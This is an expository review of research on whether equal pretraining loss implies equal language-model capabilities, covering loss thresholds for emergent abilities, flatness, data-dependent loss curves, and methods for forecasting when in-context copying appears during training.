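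## Whether models with equal loss have equal capabilities

Transformers and linear models can reach the same average loss and still differ greatly in recall. This result comes from comparing different architectures on one narrow skill, though. Engineers more often compare models with the same architecture and want to know how well they will perform across many tasks, and loss has been a good predictor of that.

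### Twelve tasks on one curve

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) makes the strongest case that models with equal loss have equal capabilities. Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 transformers, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, using the same tokenizer and the same corpus of four parts English to one part Chinese. They trained the three main models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens and tested a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens. The other 28 models had at most 6 billion weights and trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. Each of these had its own learning-rate schedule, so the researchers could compare finished runs as well as checkpoints.

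The models took six kinds of test in each language: quiz questions, commonsense, reading comprehension, pronouns, examinations and maths word problems. On a plot of score against loss, the three main models traced the same curve. The rank correlation ranged from −0.996 on TriviaQA to −0.804 on MMLU. (It is negative because scores rise as the loss falls.)

Models of different sizes score about the same at equal loss, although the larger ones reach that loss with less text. This is stronger evidence of a link between loss and capability than high correlations alone, because the loss falls and most scores rise during any run. The 28 shorter runs also showed similar scores at equal loss, as did most of the published results for Meta's LLaMA models. The exception was the largest LLaMA, which did worse than smaller ones at equal loss during the first tenth of its training. Du and colleagues suspect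 that smoothing in the published plots caused this.

Nothing guarantees such a result, since two models could reach the same average by being good at different things. Mostly, these didn't.

### A threshold at 2.2 nats

Scores on eight of the tests rose from the start. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2 nats, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU, its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, the maths problems of GSM8K, and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Du and colleagues describe such an ability with a threshold η:

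score above chance = f(L) if L < η, and 0 otherwise

The function f rises as the loss L falls. When models train on the same amount of text, larger ones have lower losses, so a threshold in loss will look like a threshold in size. That would explain why earlier researchers saw these abilities appear only in large models.

Schaeffer and colleagues had argued that all-or-nothing scoring creates such jumps. In reply, Du's group rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures. The first, the probability of the correct option, stayed flat until the same threshold. The second, the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the right answer, improved earlier.

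The researchers explain this early improvement with two models that ignore the question. One always gives option A a probability of 1. With four equally common answers, its average Brier score is 1.5. The other gives every option 0.25 and scores 0.75 (lower is better). A fall from 1.5 to 0.75 therefore shows only that a model has stopped favouring some letters. A score below 0.75 indicates some knowledge of the answers, and the trained models scored below 0.75 only once they reached the loss threshold.

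This is a good reply for the two examinations. The multiple-choice format can't explain the threshold either, because RACE, a reading test with a similar format, improved from the start. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to difficulty. But they didn't rescore the two maths tests, where a model has to get a whole calculation right, so scoring could still explain part of the threshold there.

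### Three routes to the lowest possible loss

Two years earlier, Liu, Xie and colleagues at Stanford (2022) had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*. To be certain that their models had equal losses, they generated artificial text from known rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss exactly. It was 3.196 nats for text from a random grammar, 3.758 for text from a simpler statistical process, and 1.865 for text sampled from an existing language model.

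The networks learned to fill in a hidden token from the text on both sides of it, as the older model BERT does. To test them, the researchers mostly froze the network and trained a simple classifier on its internal states, for example to recognize a grammatical category that the rules had used but the text didn't show. They found three ways to change the results while the loss stayed at or near its minimum:

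- Longer training helped. Accuracy kept rising after the loss had converged.
- Larger models did better, by 6.9, 4.5 and 2.0 percentage points on the three kinds of text.
- A different training procedure could do harm. The researchers added an objective designed to spoil later performance without raising the loss.

The table shows the third comparison for a model with 235 million weights on two classification tasks. The last row shows an imaginary model that stores only the exact probabilities.

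| Training | Loss (nats) | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| With the harmful objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Table of exact probabilities | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The model with the perfect loss performs worst. Its probabilities are correct but poorly suited as inputs to a classifier, whereas an ordinary network's internal states already contain something closer to the grammar.

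This bears on the delay in copying less directly than it seems to. Two models that both reach the minimum loss assign the same probabilities throughout that kind of text, so they behave identically when prompted with more of it. The differences that Liu and colleagues found appear when someone trains the models further or reads their internal states. Du's group used prompts alone, and its models were far from any minimum, so the two papers hardly conflict.

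### What flatness adds

Liu's group looked for a property other than loss that would separate the better models from the worse, and settled on flatness. The loss depends on every weight in the network, and at a minimum any small change to the weights leaves it the same or raises it. At a flat minimum it rises slowly. The researchers measured this by the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum over all weights of how sharply the loss curves upward as that weight changes. If someone adds a small random number with variance s² to every weight, the loss rises on average by

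½ × s² × trace

On a third classification task, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the model with the harmful objective. The higher trace means that the same disturbance would raise that model's loss 2.4 times as much. Larger models were also flatter, and models became flatter with further training after the loss had converged.

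Liu and colleagues proved two results about flatness, one of which concerns how training finds it. Suppose the lowest-loss settings of the weights form a smooth connected surface, and training has reached it. The average gradient there is zero, but the gradient from any single batch is not, because text remains partly unpredictable, so the weights keep jittering. The proof shows that, for a very small learning rate, this jitter moves the model along the surface towards lower trace, over a number of updates proportional to 1/(learning rate)². The model can therefore keep changing in a useful direction while its loss stays constant.

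The other proof links flatness to performance on a new task in one small case. The training text has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, with one bracket hidden. A network can find the hidden bracket by counting the two kinds, or it can fit the answers with many random features. Both solutions solve the training task perfectly, but the flattest solution is the one that counts brackets. The new task is to find the difference between the two counts in any string. After seeing n examples of it, the flattest solution solves it exactly with a probability of at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ.

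The first proof covers plain gradient descent, while the experiments used AdamW, which calculates updates differently. The second proof covers a one-layer network on a toy language. For language models in general, the link between flatness and later performance is a correlation from small experiments. The proof of drift comes closest to a theory of learning after the loss stops falling, but it assumes a minimum that no large model has reached, so it can't explain what happens in ordinary training while the loss is still falling slowly.

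### Changing one part of the recipe at a time

Du's models shared a recipe, so the study couldn't show which parts of the recipe mattered. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, varied the parts separately, using more than 6,000 checkpoints. They compared each model's loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks. The two followed a simple curve:

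test loss ≈ K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that this kind of model can reach on the text and on the test, and K and κ describe the curve's shape. A change to the recipe moves the model along the curve if it only makes the model better or worse, but moves it to a different curve if it changes the test loss that goes with a given loss on the text.

Changing the training text put models on clearly different curves. Changing the tokenizer or the architecture had little effect, and changing the model's size, the context length, the learning rate or the weight decay had almost none. The table compares Mamba, which has a fixed-size state, with a Llama-style transformer. Both models have about 420 million weights and were trained on about 8 billion tokens.

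| Training text | Loss on held-out text of the same kind (both models) | Average test loss, Mamba | Average test loss, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 2.90 | 3.88 | 4.04 |
| The Pile, copyrighted text removed | 2.75 | 4.70 | 4.68 |
| C4 (web pages) | 3.17 | 4.75 | 4.78 |

Training on the Pile instead of FineWeb-Edu raises the test loss by 0.6 to 0.8, while swapping the architecture changes it by at most 0.16. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that models trained on the same text to the same loss will perform similarly, though their results can differ more on individual tests than on average. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the two models trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 5.27 and 5.73.

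These experiments don't contradict the recall gaps between architectures, because none of the benchmarks requires a model to find a detail far back in its input. The study also covers fewer optimizers than its summary suggests. The researchers tried Adam and AdamW but left Adam out because most of its runs failed to converge, so the remaining comparisons are all between different settings of AdamW. The runs stopped at about 20 tokens per weight, far fewer than developers now use to train small models.

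In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) call the pattern the perplexity-capability correspondence and base their method on it. They tune models with 4 to 34 million weights and compare designs by loss alone, assuming that lower loss will mean better abilities as long as the training text stays the same.

### When the text changes

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed models that another group had trained on different corpora. Comparing such models by loss requires measuring the loss on a common text, and the choice of text can change which models look better at a given loss. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, models trained on RedPajama looked better at a given loss than models trained on C4 when the loss was measured on C4's web pages, but worse when it was measured on a collection of program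 code.

The likely reason is that RedPajama contains code and C4 is mostly prose. A model trained on RedPajama gets a low loss on code without being especially good at conversation. A model trained on C4 that matches its loss on code has to be stronger overall.

The same paper sorted 46 tasks by how scores changed as loss fell. Only 18, or 39%, improved smoothly enough to extrapolate. The rest jumped, got worse, rose and then fell, or showed no clear trend. Some of this irregularity may come from the tests rather than the models. On CommonsenseQA, one research group's scores rose and then fell while another's followed a clear trend, and the two groups had used different numbers of answer options.

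The 39% figure doesn't refute Du's group, because a score can depend entirely on loss and still be impossible to extrapolate. In Du's experiments, for example, models with a loss of 2.1 all do about equally well on MMLU, but nobody could have predicted how well from models with a loss of 2.3.

The training text matters so much partly because a model has limited capacity to learn. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* describes experiments by Gu and colleagues, who mixed a small share of invented biographies into a large web corpus. Below a critical share, the model memorized almost none of the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. It used its capacity on the web text instead, which lowered the loss more. The survey also cites a case in which two models with matching perplexity behaved very differently after the kind of text changed.

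### Same text, nearly the same loss, better at maths

Models with the same training text, architecture and size pose a more serious challenge to the correspondence between loss and capability. In *Nexus*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed only how the training updates combine information from different kinds of text.

A corpus mixes many sources, such as prose, code and mathematics, and the training loss is an average over them. Each source has its own best setting of the weights. A model can sit at a compromise far from all of these settings, or in a place where they lie close together, and the average loss may be the same in both. Chen's group argues that the second model should do better on a new task, because the best setting for that task is probably nearby as well. Near the best setting, the extra loss on the new task is

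½ × distance² × curvature

where distance is how far the model's weights are from that setting. The curvature is the flatness that Liu's group studied. Halving it halves the extra loss, while halving the distance cuts the extra loss to a quarter.

Nobody can measure these distances during training, so Nexus relies on a related property, the extent to which improvement on one batch also helps the next. Ordinary training calculates the gradients of several small batches at the same weights and adds them up. Nexus instead takes a small step on a copy of the model after each batch and calculates the next gradient from there. It then uses the copy's total movement as the gradient for the real update. A setting called the inner learning rate controls how strongly Nexus favours directions that help across batches.

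The results for models with 3 billion weights, averaged over eight benchmarks, were:

| Training | Loss (nats) | Similarity of gradients between batches | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (AdamW) | 1.606 | 0.45 | 37.1% |
| Nexus, inner rate 0.01 | 1.598 | 0.45 | 38.2% |
| Nexus, inner rate 0.04 | 1.600 | 0.54 | 39.5% |
| Nexus, inner rate 0.10 | 1.602 | 0.55 | 40.2% |
| Nexus, inner rate 0.40 | 1.622 | 0.57 | 37.7% |

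Among the first three Nexus models, accuracy increases as the loss gets slightly worse. The last Nexus model has the highest loss in the table but is still more accurate than the model trained the standard way.

With an inner rate of 0.10, accuracy rose from 44% to 59% on GSM8K and from 32% to 40% on the harder MATH problems. These two tests account for nearly all of the average gain. On the other six, the mean improvement was less than half a point, and one score fell by 3.2 points. The loss on the correct answers is steadier evidence. It fell on all eight benchmarks, usually by about 0.03 nats, which is a real but modest difference. Accuracy follows loss only loosely, even on a single test. In a smaller pair of models with 1 billion weights in total, the loss on GSM8K answers fell by the same 0.03 nats, but accuracy rose by only two points.

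Chen and colleagues found benchmark questions in public corpora, so they did most of this work on a private one. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the main experiment exactly. They also attribute one gain in accuracy mainly to lower loss. Muon, a newer optimizer, lowered the loss by 0.029 nats compared with AdamW and raised average accuracy by 2.3 points.

### A late ability can still depend on loss

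Lv's models learned to copy random strings at 15 billion tokens, long after their loss had levelled off. This result is compatible with the finding by Du's group that loss predicts performance.

Part of the explanation is that Du's experiments weren't designed to detect such a delay. The checkpoints were 43 billion tokens apart, so a change at 15 billion would be over before the first one. More importantly, none of the twelve tests measures exact copying, and the surge may not have come at 15 billion tokens in those models. If it depends on the number of updates, as Lv's batch-size comparison suggests, the 32-billion-weight model would have reached it much later. That model processed about 18 million tokens per update, so 28,600 updates would have taken it about 520 billion tokens, or twelve checkpoints. It is unknown whether that number of updates applies to such a different model, but a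 copying test on those checkpoints could have settled the question.

An ability can also appear late simply because it requires the loss to fall below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 2.2 nats and a model's loss is 2.3, of which 0.4 would disappear with unlimited text. By the formula that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, reaching 2.2 takes about 2.2 times as much text. On a plot that starts above 10 nats, the curve looks flat during this drop. An observer would see the ability appear long after the loss seemed to level off, even though the loss determined exactly when it appeared.

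That observer could not have used the threshold as a warning. The value of 2.2 became known only after models had crossed it, and it applies to one tokenizer and one mixture of English and Chinese. Du's 28 shorter runs all stayed close to chance on the four difficult tests, so those runs alone gave no sign that scores were about to rise.

Models described as having equal loss also never have exactly the same loss. Researchers usually treat a difference of 0.01 nats as negligible, but rare repeated pairs make up so little of most text that two models can differ greatly in copying while their losses differ by less than that. This can happen even when the models' scores on quiz questions, plotted against loss, lie on one curve.

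### When loss ranks models reliably

The comparisons that matter most to buyers and regulators are between models from different developers, which usually differ in their text, tokenizer and training method all at once. Loss is a poor guide there. It ranks models well under narrower conditions:

- The models trained on the same text, and the loss comes from the same held-out text. This is the condition with the most evidence behind it.
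- They share a tokenizer, or the researchers measure loss per byte, since a tokenizer with longer tokens makes each one harder to predict. Models that also generate images have a similar problem with no bytes to fall back on. *Studying Image Tokenizers as Visual Languages in Unified Multimodal Models* (2026) found that the loss on images generated from text tracked their quality for any one way of dividing images into tokens, but not between different ways.
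- They trained with the same objective and much the same method. The model that Şahin and colleagues trained without a reward for copying had a loss more than a nat above normal, yet scored almost as well on their 34 tasks. Smaller changes can matter too. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), which compared models that differed only in weight decay, a lower loss usually went with better downstream results, but three of the five groups of models contained exceptions.
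- The difference in loss is large enough to show. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compared two models with 130 million weights whose losses differed by 0.017 nats. Their average accuracies were 41.7% and 42.0%, and each model won some of the seven tests. At that size, models do little better than chance on several of them. Scores also fluctuate within a run, as *Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining* (2025) documents for models of up to 13 billion weights, so one checkpoint of each model may not be enough.
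- The ability is broad. An average over many tasks draws on many kinds of token, as the loss does. A single skill may not, and even one skill can have parts that arrive separately. Daniels, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Prediction Mechanisms for In-Context Recall*, trained small transformers to resume a sequence seen earlier in the input. The models learned to continue a resumed sequence well before they learned to produce its first item, and checkpoints of OLMo showed a similar gap on a translation task.

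## Forecasting a capability from measurements other than average loss

Among similar models, loss predicts broad performance well, but it is a poor predictor of when a narrow ability such as copying will appear. Because researchers know how the copying circuit works, they can also look for its parts during training. An induction head depends on information from a previous-token head in an earlier layer, so researchers who see the previous-token head form may be able to predict when copying will follow.

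Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested this on 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seeds. The training text was an artificial language with many repeated passages. Outside those passages, the probability of each next token depended only on the current one. Howe tracked two quantities:

- The previous-token score is the largest share of attention that any first-layer head pays to the token just before the current one. A score of 0.10 triggers the alarm.
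- The copy advantage is the number of nats the model gains on a random sequence when it can copy from an earlier occurrence. Copying counts as having arrived when the advantage reaches 2 nats, roughly a sevenfold rise in probability, at two measurements in a row.

Copying appeared between updates 5,650 and 7,400, depending on the run. The formula that Aoyama and colleagues fitted can't explain this spread, because it predicts the same date for all runs with the same batch and context size. The alarm dates could explain it, since runs that triggered the alarm early also tended to copy early, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The alarm came a median of 975 updates before copying, about 15% of the training it took to reach copying.

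To turn the alarm into a forecast of when copying would appear, Howe used 15 of the runs to set the width of a forecast window and the other 15 to test it. The windows were 300 updates wide, while the actual times of appearance spanned 1,750 updates. Copying appeared inside the window in all 15 test runs.

### Correlation and warning time

Howe tried many thresholds on the training loss with hindsight, and the best one, 2.077 nats, ranked the runs equally well, with a correlation of 0.977. But the median warning was only 50 updates, and in the worst case the loss crossed the threshold 25 updates after copying had arrived. By then the fall in loss was largely the effect of copying.

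Rank correlation compares only the order of the runs, so an alarm that sounded at the exact moment copying arrived would have a perfect correlation of 1 but give no warning. A useful forecast must both give early warning and order the runs correctly. If an alarm sounded at update 100 in every run, it would give thousands of updates of warning but would not show which run would copy first. Howe had planned to compare the methods by correlation alone and reports that choice as a mistake.

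The loss threshold is probably a better predictor here than it would be in ordinary pre-training, because the artificial text is so repetitive that learning to copy noticeably lowers the average loss.

### Runs that could never learn to copy

A warning system also has to avoid false alarms. To test this, Howe trained 15 models that could not learn to copy. Ten were trained on the same language without any repetition, and five had only one layer. The system gave no warning for any of the 15.

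Howe had expected the previous-token head to form in the first ten runs anyway. It didn't, because without repetition a model needs only the current token to predict the next one. Howe therefore designed a second language in which the next token also depends on the preceding one. A previous-token head improves predictions in this language even if the model never learns to copy. In ten runs with this language where copying could not form, the alarm went off every time, between updates 650 and 4,400.

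Ordinary text is more like the second language. For example, what follows "York" depends partly on whether "New" came before it. So a previous-token head alone is poor evidence that a real model will soon learn to copy.

The revised alarm goes off only when the same measurement shows both a high previous-token score and an early, slight rise in the copy advantage. The slight rise alone had briefly set off false alarms in two of ten runs, but the combined signal gave none in either language. In ten runs on the second language that learned to copy, the alarms came in the same order as the onset of copying, with a median warning of 1,900 updates.

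Across all the experiments, the right signal for each language produced no false alarms in 33 blocked runs. Howe calls this a certified false-alarm rate, which is too strong, because a method with an 8% false-alarm rate would still produce none in 33 such runs about one time in sixteen.

### From a fixed lead to a fixed fraction

Howe then applied the original rule, which forecast copying 825 to 1,125 updates after the alarm, to new configurations without adjusting it. The forecast was right in all 10 runs for a wider model trained on less repetition, and in 9 of 10 runs for a new language of the original type. There were no false alarms in six blocked runs.

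The gap between the alarm and copying did not stay fixed when the pace of training changed. Halving the learning rate made the gap 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. But the total time to copying also grew. Over 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84% of that time, with a range from 74% to 90%. Based on the median, if the alarm comes at update 10,000, copying should appear near update 11,900.

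In a third blind test, with a learning rate Howe had not used before, copying appeared within the forecast range in all five runs. But the range is wide, from 1.11 to 1.36 times the update number of the alarm. For an alarm at update 5,250, the window is about 1,300 updates instead of 300, wide enough to cover most of the spread among the original 30 runs. The new rule works across more settings but is less useful for distinguishing one seed from another. The 84% also depends on where Howe set the alarm, and nobody knows why the fraction stays so steady.

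### The same order in Pythia and OLMo

In published models, Howe found checkpoints at which the previous-token head had formed but copying had not yet arrived:

| Model | Tokens so far | Previous-token score | Copy advantage (nats) | Copying present by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 1.07 billion | 0.37 | 0.02 | 2.1 billion tokens |
| OLMo | 8 billion | 0.43 | 0.71 | 12 billion tokens |
| OLMo-2 | 1 billion | 0.22 | −0.14 | 21 billion tokens |

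These models were trained on real text, so the order of events isn't unique to artificial languages. The length of the warning is much less certain, and for OLMo-2 it could be anywhere from almost nothing to 20 billion tokens.

All five Pythia models that Howe tested began copying between the same two checkpoints, so they can't show whether the method works for individual runs. The extra Pythia seeds would not help much either, because they have checkpoints at updates 512 and 1,000 but none between. The smallest model later partly lost its induction heads. Its prefix-matching score fell from 0.93 to 0.36 by 67 billion tokens, which is a reason to keep measuring after the ability appears.

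Dong, another researcher working alone, made a similar forecast from public checkpoints. In five Pythia models, induction heads formed about 1.241 times as far into training as the previous-token head. Dong used that ratio to predict when induction heads formed in six more Pythia models, with a median error of 5%. In OLMo-1B, the ratio was 1.244. As a check, Dong also forecast from 200 random heads, and the error was 42.5%, compared with 8.7% for the previous-token head.

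The Pythia result is a weaker test than it appears. Five of the six additional models are versions of Pythia trained on deduplicated text, and Pythia models of different sizes form induction heads at about the same time. Predicting the same time for every Pythia model might have worked nearly as well. OLMo is a more independent test, but it is only one model.

Tracking a fixed list of heads would also be unreliable. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed induction heads in Pythia, OLMo and the mixture-of-experts model OLMoE. Of the heads that were in the early or final circuit, only about a third were in both. A monitor therefore has to test every head at each checkpoint, and it needs checkpoints from early in training. OLMoE's first public checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens, already has induction heads, so it is too late for forecasting their appearance.

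### Most abilities have no known precursor

Researchers can watch a circuit form only if they know its parts. They know the parts for copying and for a few other narrow tasks, such as choosing whether "Mary" or "John" completes a sentence. Nobody has a comparable list of parts for solving a word problem or writing a working program.

A general signal would avoid this requirement, but Howe didn't find a reliable one. In an earlier set of grokking experiments, a measurement that required no knowledge of the task seemed to give 34,200 updates of warning. It failed on new runs, which showed that it had been responding mostly to Howe's changes to the training.

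The forecasting study is also small. Howe ran it alone on one graphics card, and the controlled runs cover only one ability, two-layer models and artificial text. Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository before each blind test, but no outside organization held them. A developer with a single large run would lack the repeated seeds and blocked runs that Howe used for calibration.

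Developers can still use known attention heads to follow an ability that a model already has. Liang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training*, studied Hunyuan-A13B, a model with 80 billion weights, as Tencent trained it to handle longer inputs. They scored how often each head attended to the passage that the model was copying. The average score of the heads that did this from the start correlated at 0.79 with later results on long-context tests. Scoring heads takes far less computation than fine-tuning every checkpoint. But head scores and test results both tend to rise during training, so the correlation has the same weakness as the routing measures in OLMoE.

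### Loss on the correct answers to a task

For most abilities, developers measure behaviour instead of circuits. One inexpensive method is to give the model a question together with its correct answer and calculate the loss on the answer alone. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, expresses this in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ p(answer) / length of the answer in bytes

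If the answer is "Michelle", which has eight bytes, and the model gives it a probability of 1/16, the result is 0.5 bits per byte. If the probability rises to 1/4, the result falls to 0.25. A right-or-wrong score might not change, and the average loss on general text would not reveal the improvement.

*Signal and Noise* (2025) compared this measure with standard benchmark scores. On almost all tasks, the measure made differences between models easier to distinguish from random fluctuations, and it made small models' results a better guide to which larger model would perform better.

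The advantage of using the probability of the correct answer shrinks as models improve. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, looked for scoring methods whose scores rise steadily during training, are clearly above chance and rank models consistently. For 26 models with 2 billion weights, the probability of the correct answer did better in 93% of its comparisons with other scoring methods. For three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, it did better in 63%. Accuracy becomes more informative once a model is well above chance.

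A test score can also stop being informative near the top of its scale. Liang and colleagues hid a sentence in a long document and asked Hunyuan about it. The score was nearly perfect after 20 billion tokens of long-context training and stayed at 100% after 50 billion, but the loss on the answers kept falling until about 150 billion. The loss also correlated somewhat more strongly with later results on long-context tests, averaging −0.82 compared with 0.75 for the score.

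This measurement requires one pass through the model per question and no text generation, but someone has to choose the task and supply the answers beforehand. A model can also score well by assigning a fairly high probability to the correct wording, even if it would not have produced that answer itself.

### Loss on chosen tokens

Developers can also average the loss over only the tokens that depend on the ability they care about. *Olmo 3* includes a version of this measure that counts only difficult tokens in conversations between users and chatbots.

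In *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a finished model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, to find tokens that depend on distant text. The model predicts each token twice, first with the full input of 32,000 tokens and then with a local chunk of 4,000. A token counts as dependent on distant text if its loss is below 2 nats with the full input and more than 2 nats higher with the chunk. For example, if a name has a probability of 0.50 with the full input and 0.05 with the chunk, its losses are 0.69 and 3.00 nats, so it counts. If the probability with the chunk were 0.10, the losses would differ by only 1.61 nats and the name would not count.

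The average loss mixes these tokens with many that don't need distant text. On the chosen tokens alone, the improvement is regular enough to extrapolate. Qiao's group fitted a formula to models of four sizes and predicted, with an average error below 2%, the loss of a model more than three times larger than any of them. The forecast covers gradual improvement, not when an ability first appears.

The extra computation is two passes of the reference model over the test text, which researchers need to run only once. The reference model also limits the method, because the measurement excludes tokens that Llama can't predict. The method resembles the rule that Lindqvist and Orvieto used to reweight training for recall, except that they used the model being trained to choose the tokens.

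At the finest level, researchers can track the loss on each token separately. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) provides loss curves for a million tokens during training. In its plotted examples, each token's loss drops within a limited stretch of training, at widely different times across tokens, while the average loss falls smoothly. These examples are among the clearest, so they don't show how common such drops are. Storing a million curves is manageable, but a drop in one of them doesn't identify which ability produced it.

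### Loss by position in the input

A model that uses distant text should predict later tokens better than earlier ones. Plotting the loss at each position shows how far into the input this improvement continues. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) explains that the usual measure, the average loss over the whole input, can be misleading.

Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 nats at each of the first 5,000 positions and 2.5 at every later one. Its average loss is 2.75 over 10,000 tokens and 2.63 over 20,000. The average keeps falling as the text gets longer, even though context beyond the first 5,000 tokens doesn't improve the model's predictions. In the paper's experiments, the recurrent models' loss began to flatten at around 5,000 tokens, while the transformer's kept falling across the full training length.

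These curves take almost no extra computation, since an ordinary evaluation already calculates the loss at every position. But they require long test documents, and they don't show which ability is responsible for an improvement. In the experiments of Şahin and colleagues, the comparison between the 50th and 500th tokens mainly reflected copying.

### Small tests and trial training at checkpoints

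The most direct approach is to test each checkpoint. *Olmo 3* uses six basic-skills tasks, in areas such as simple arithmetic, reasoning and coding, alongside larger benchmarks. Small tests take little compute, but their results are noisy. The developers replaced samples of 1,000 questions with full test sets where they could, and dropped some yes-or-no tests because models kept switching between always giving the more common answer and always giving the less common one.

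*Every Activation Boosted* (2025), the report on the Ling 2.0 models, describes two further precautions. The developers keep only benchmarks whose scores are stable during pre-training and agree with results after later training. They also average the weights of recent checkpoints before testing, which smooths the curves but could make it harder to tell when a sudden ability first appeared.

A checkpoint may also have learned something that doesn't yet appear in its test scores. *No Second Run* (2026) found that the average benchmark score of a model with 30 billion weights stayed near 61 between 4.1 and 7 trillion tokens, which looked like stagnation. When the developers briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint before testing it, the average rose from 65.3 to 66.8 across these checkpoints. The two averages come from different benchmarks, and the developers didn't repeat the fine-tuning with other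 seeds, so part of the contrast may not reflect hidden ability.

This kind of test takes much more compute. One pass over the fine-tuning data is 6.33 billion tokens, and the developers made two passes for each of 13 checkpoints and one pass for each of another 10. That comes to about 228 billion tokens, or 2% of the 11.8 trillion used for pre-training.

Trial training can reveal large differences between models that don't show up in measurements that take less compute. Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026), in *Cracks in the Foundation*, trained 26 models with 7 to 8 billion weights on the same 140 billion tokens, varying mainly details of the architecture. They then trained each model on long documents for another 10 billion tokens. Scores on HELMET, a long-context test, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. The loss at the end of pre-training accounted for 29% of the variation in these scores, and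 the average loss on the correct answers to 16 routine benchmarks accounted for 17%.

The trial made these short runs 7% longer, but would add a far smaller percentage to a run of several trillion tokens. Bertsch and colleagues repeated the trial at several points in a longer run for two of the architectures. The gap between the two was already visible in the early trials and remained consistent from 140 billion tokens onwards, so a developer could have identified the weaker design long before pre-training ended.
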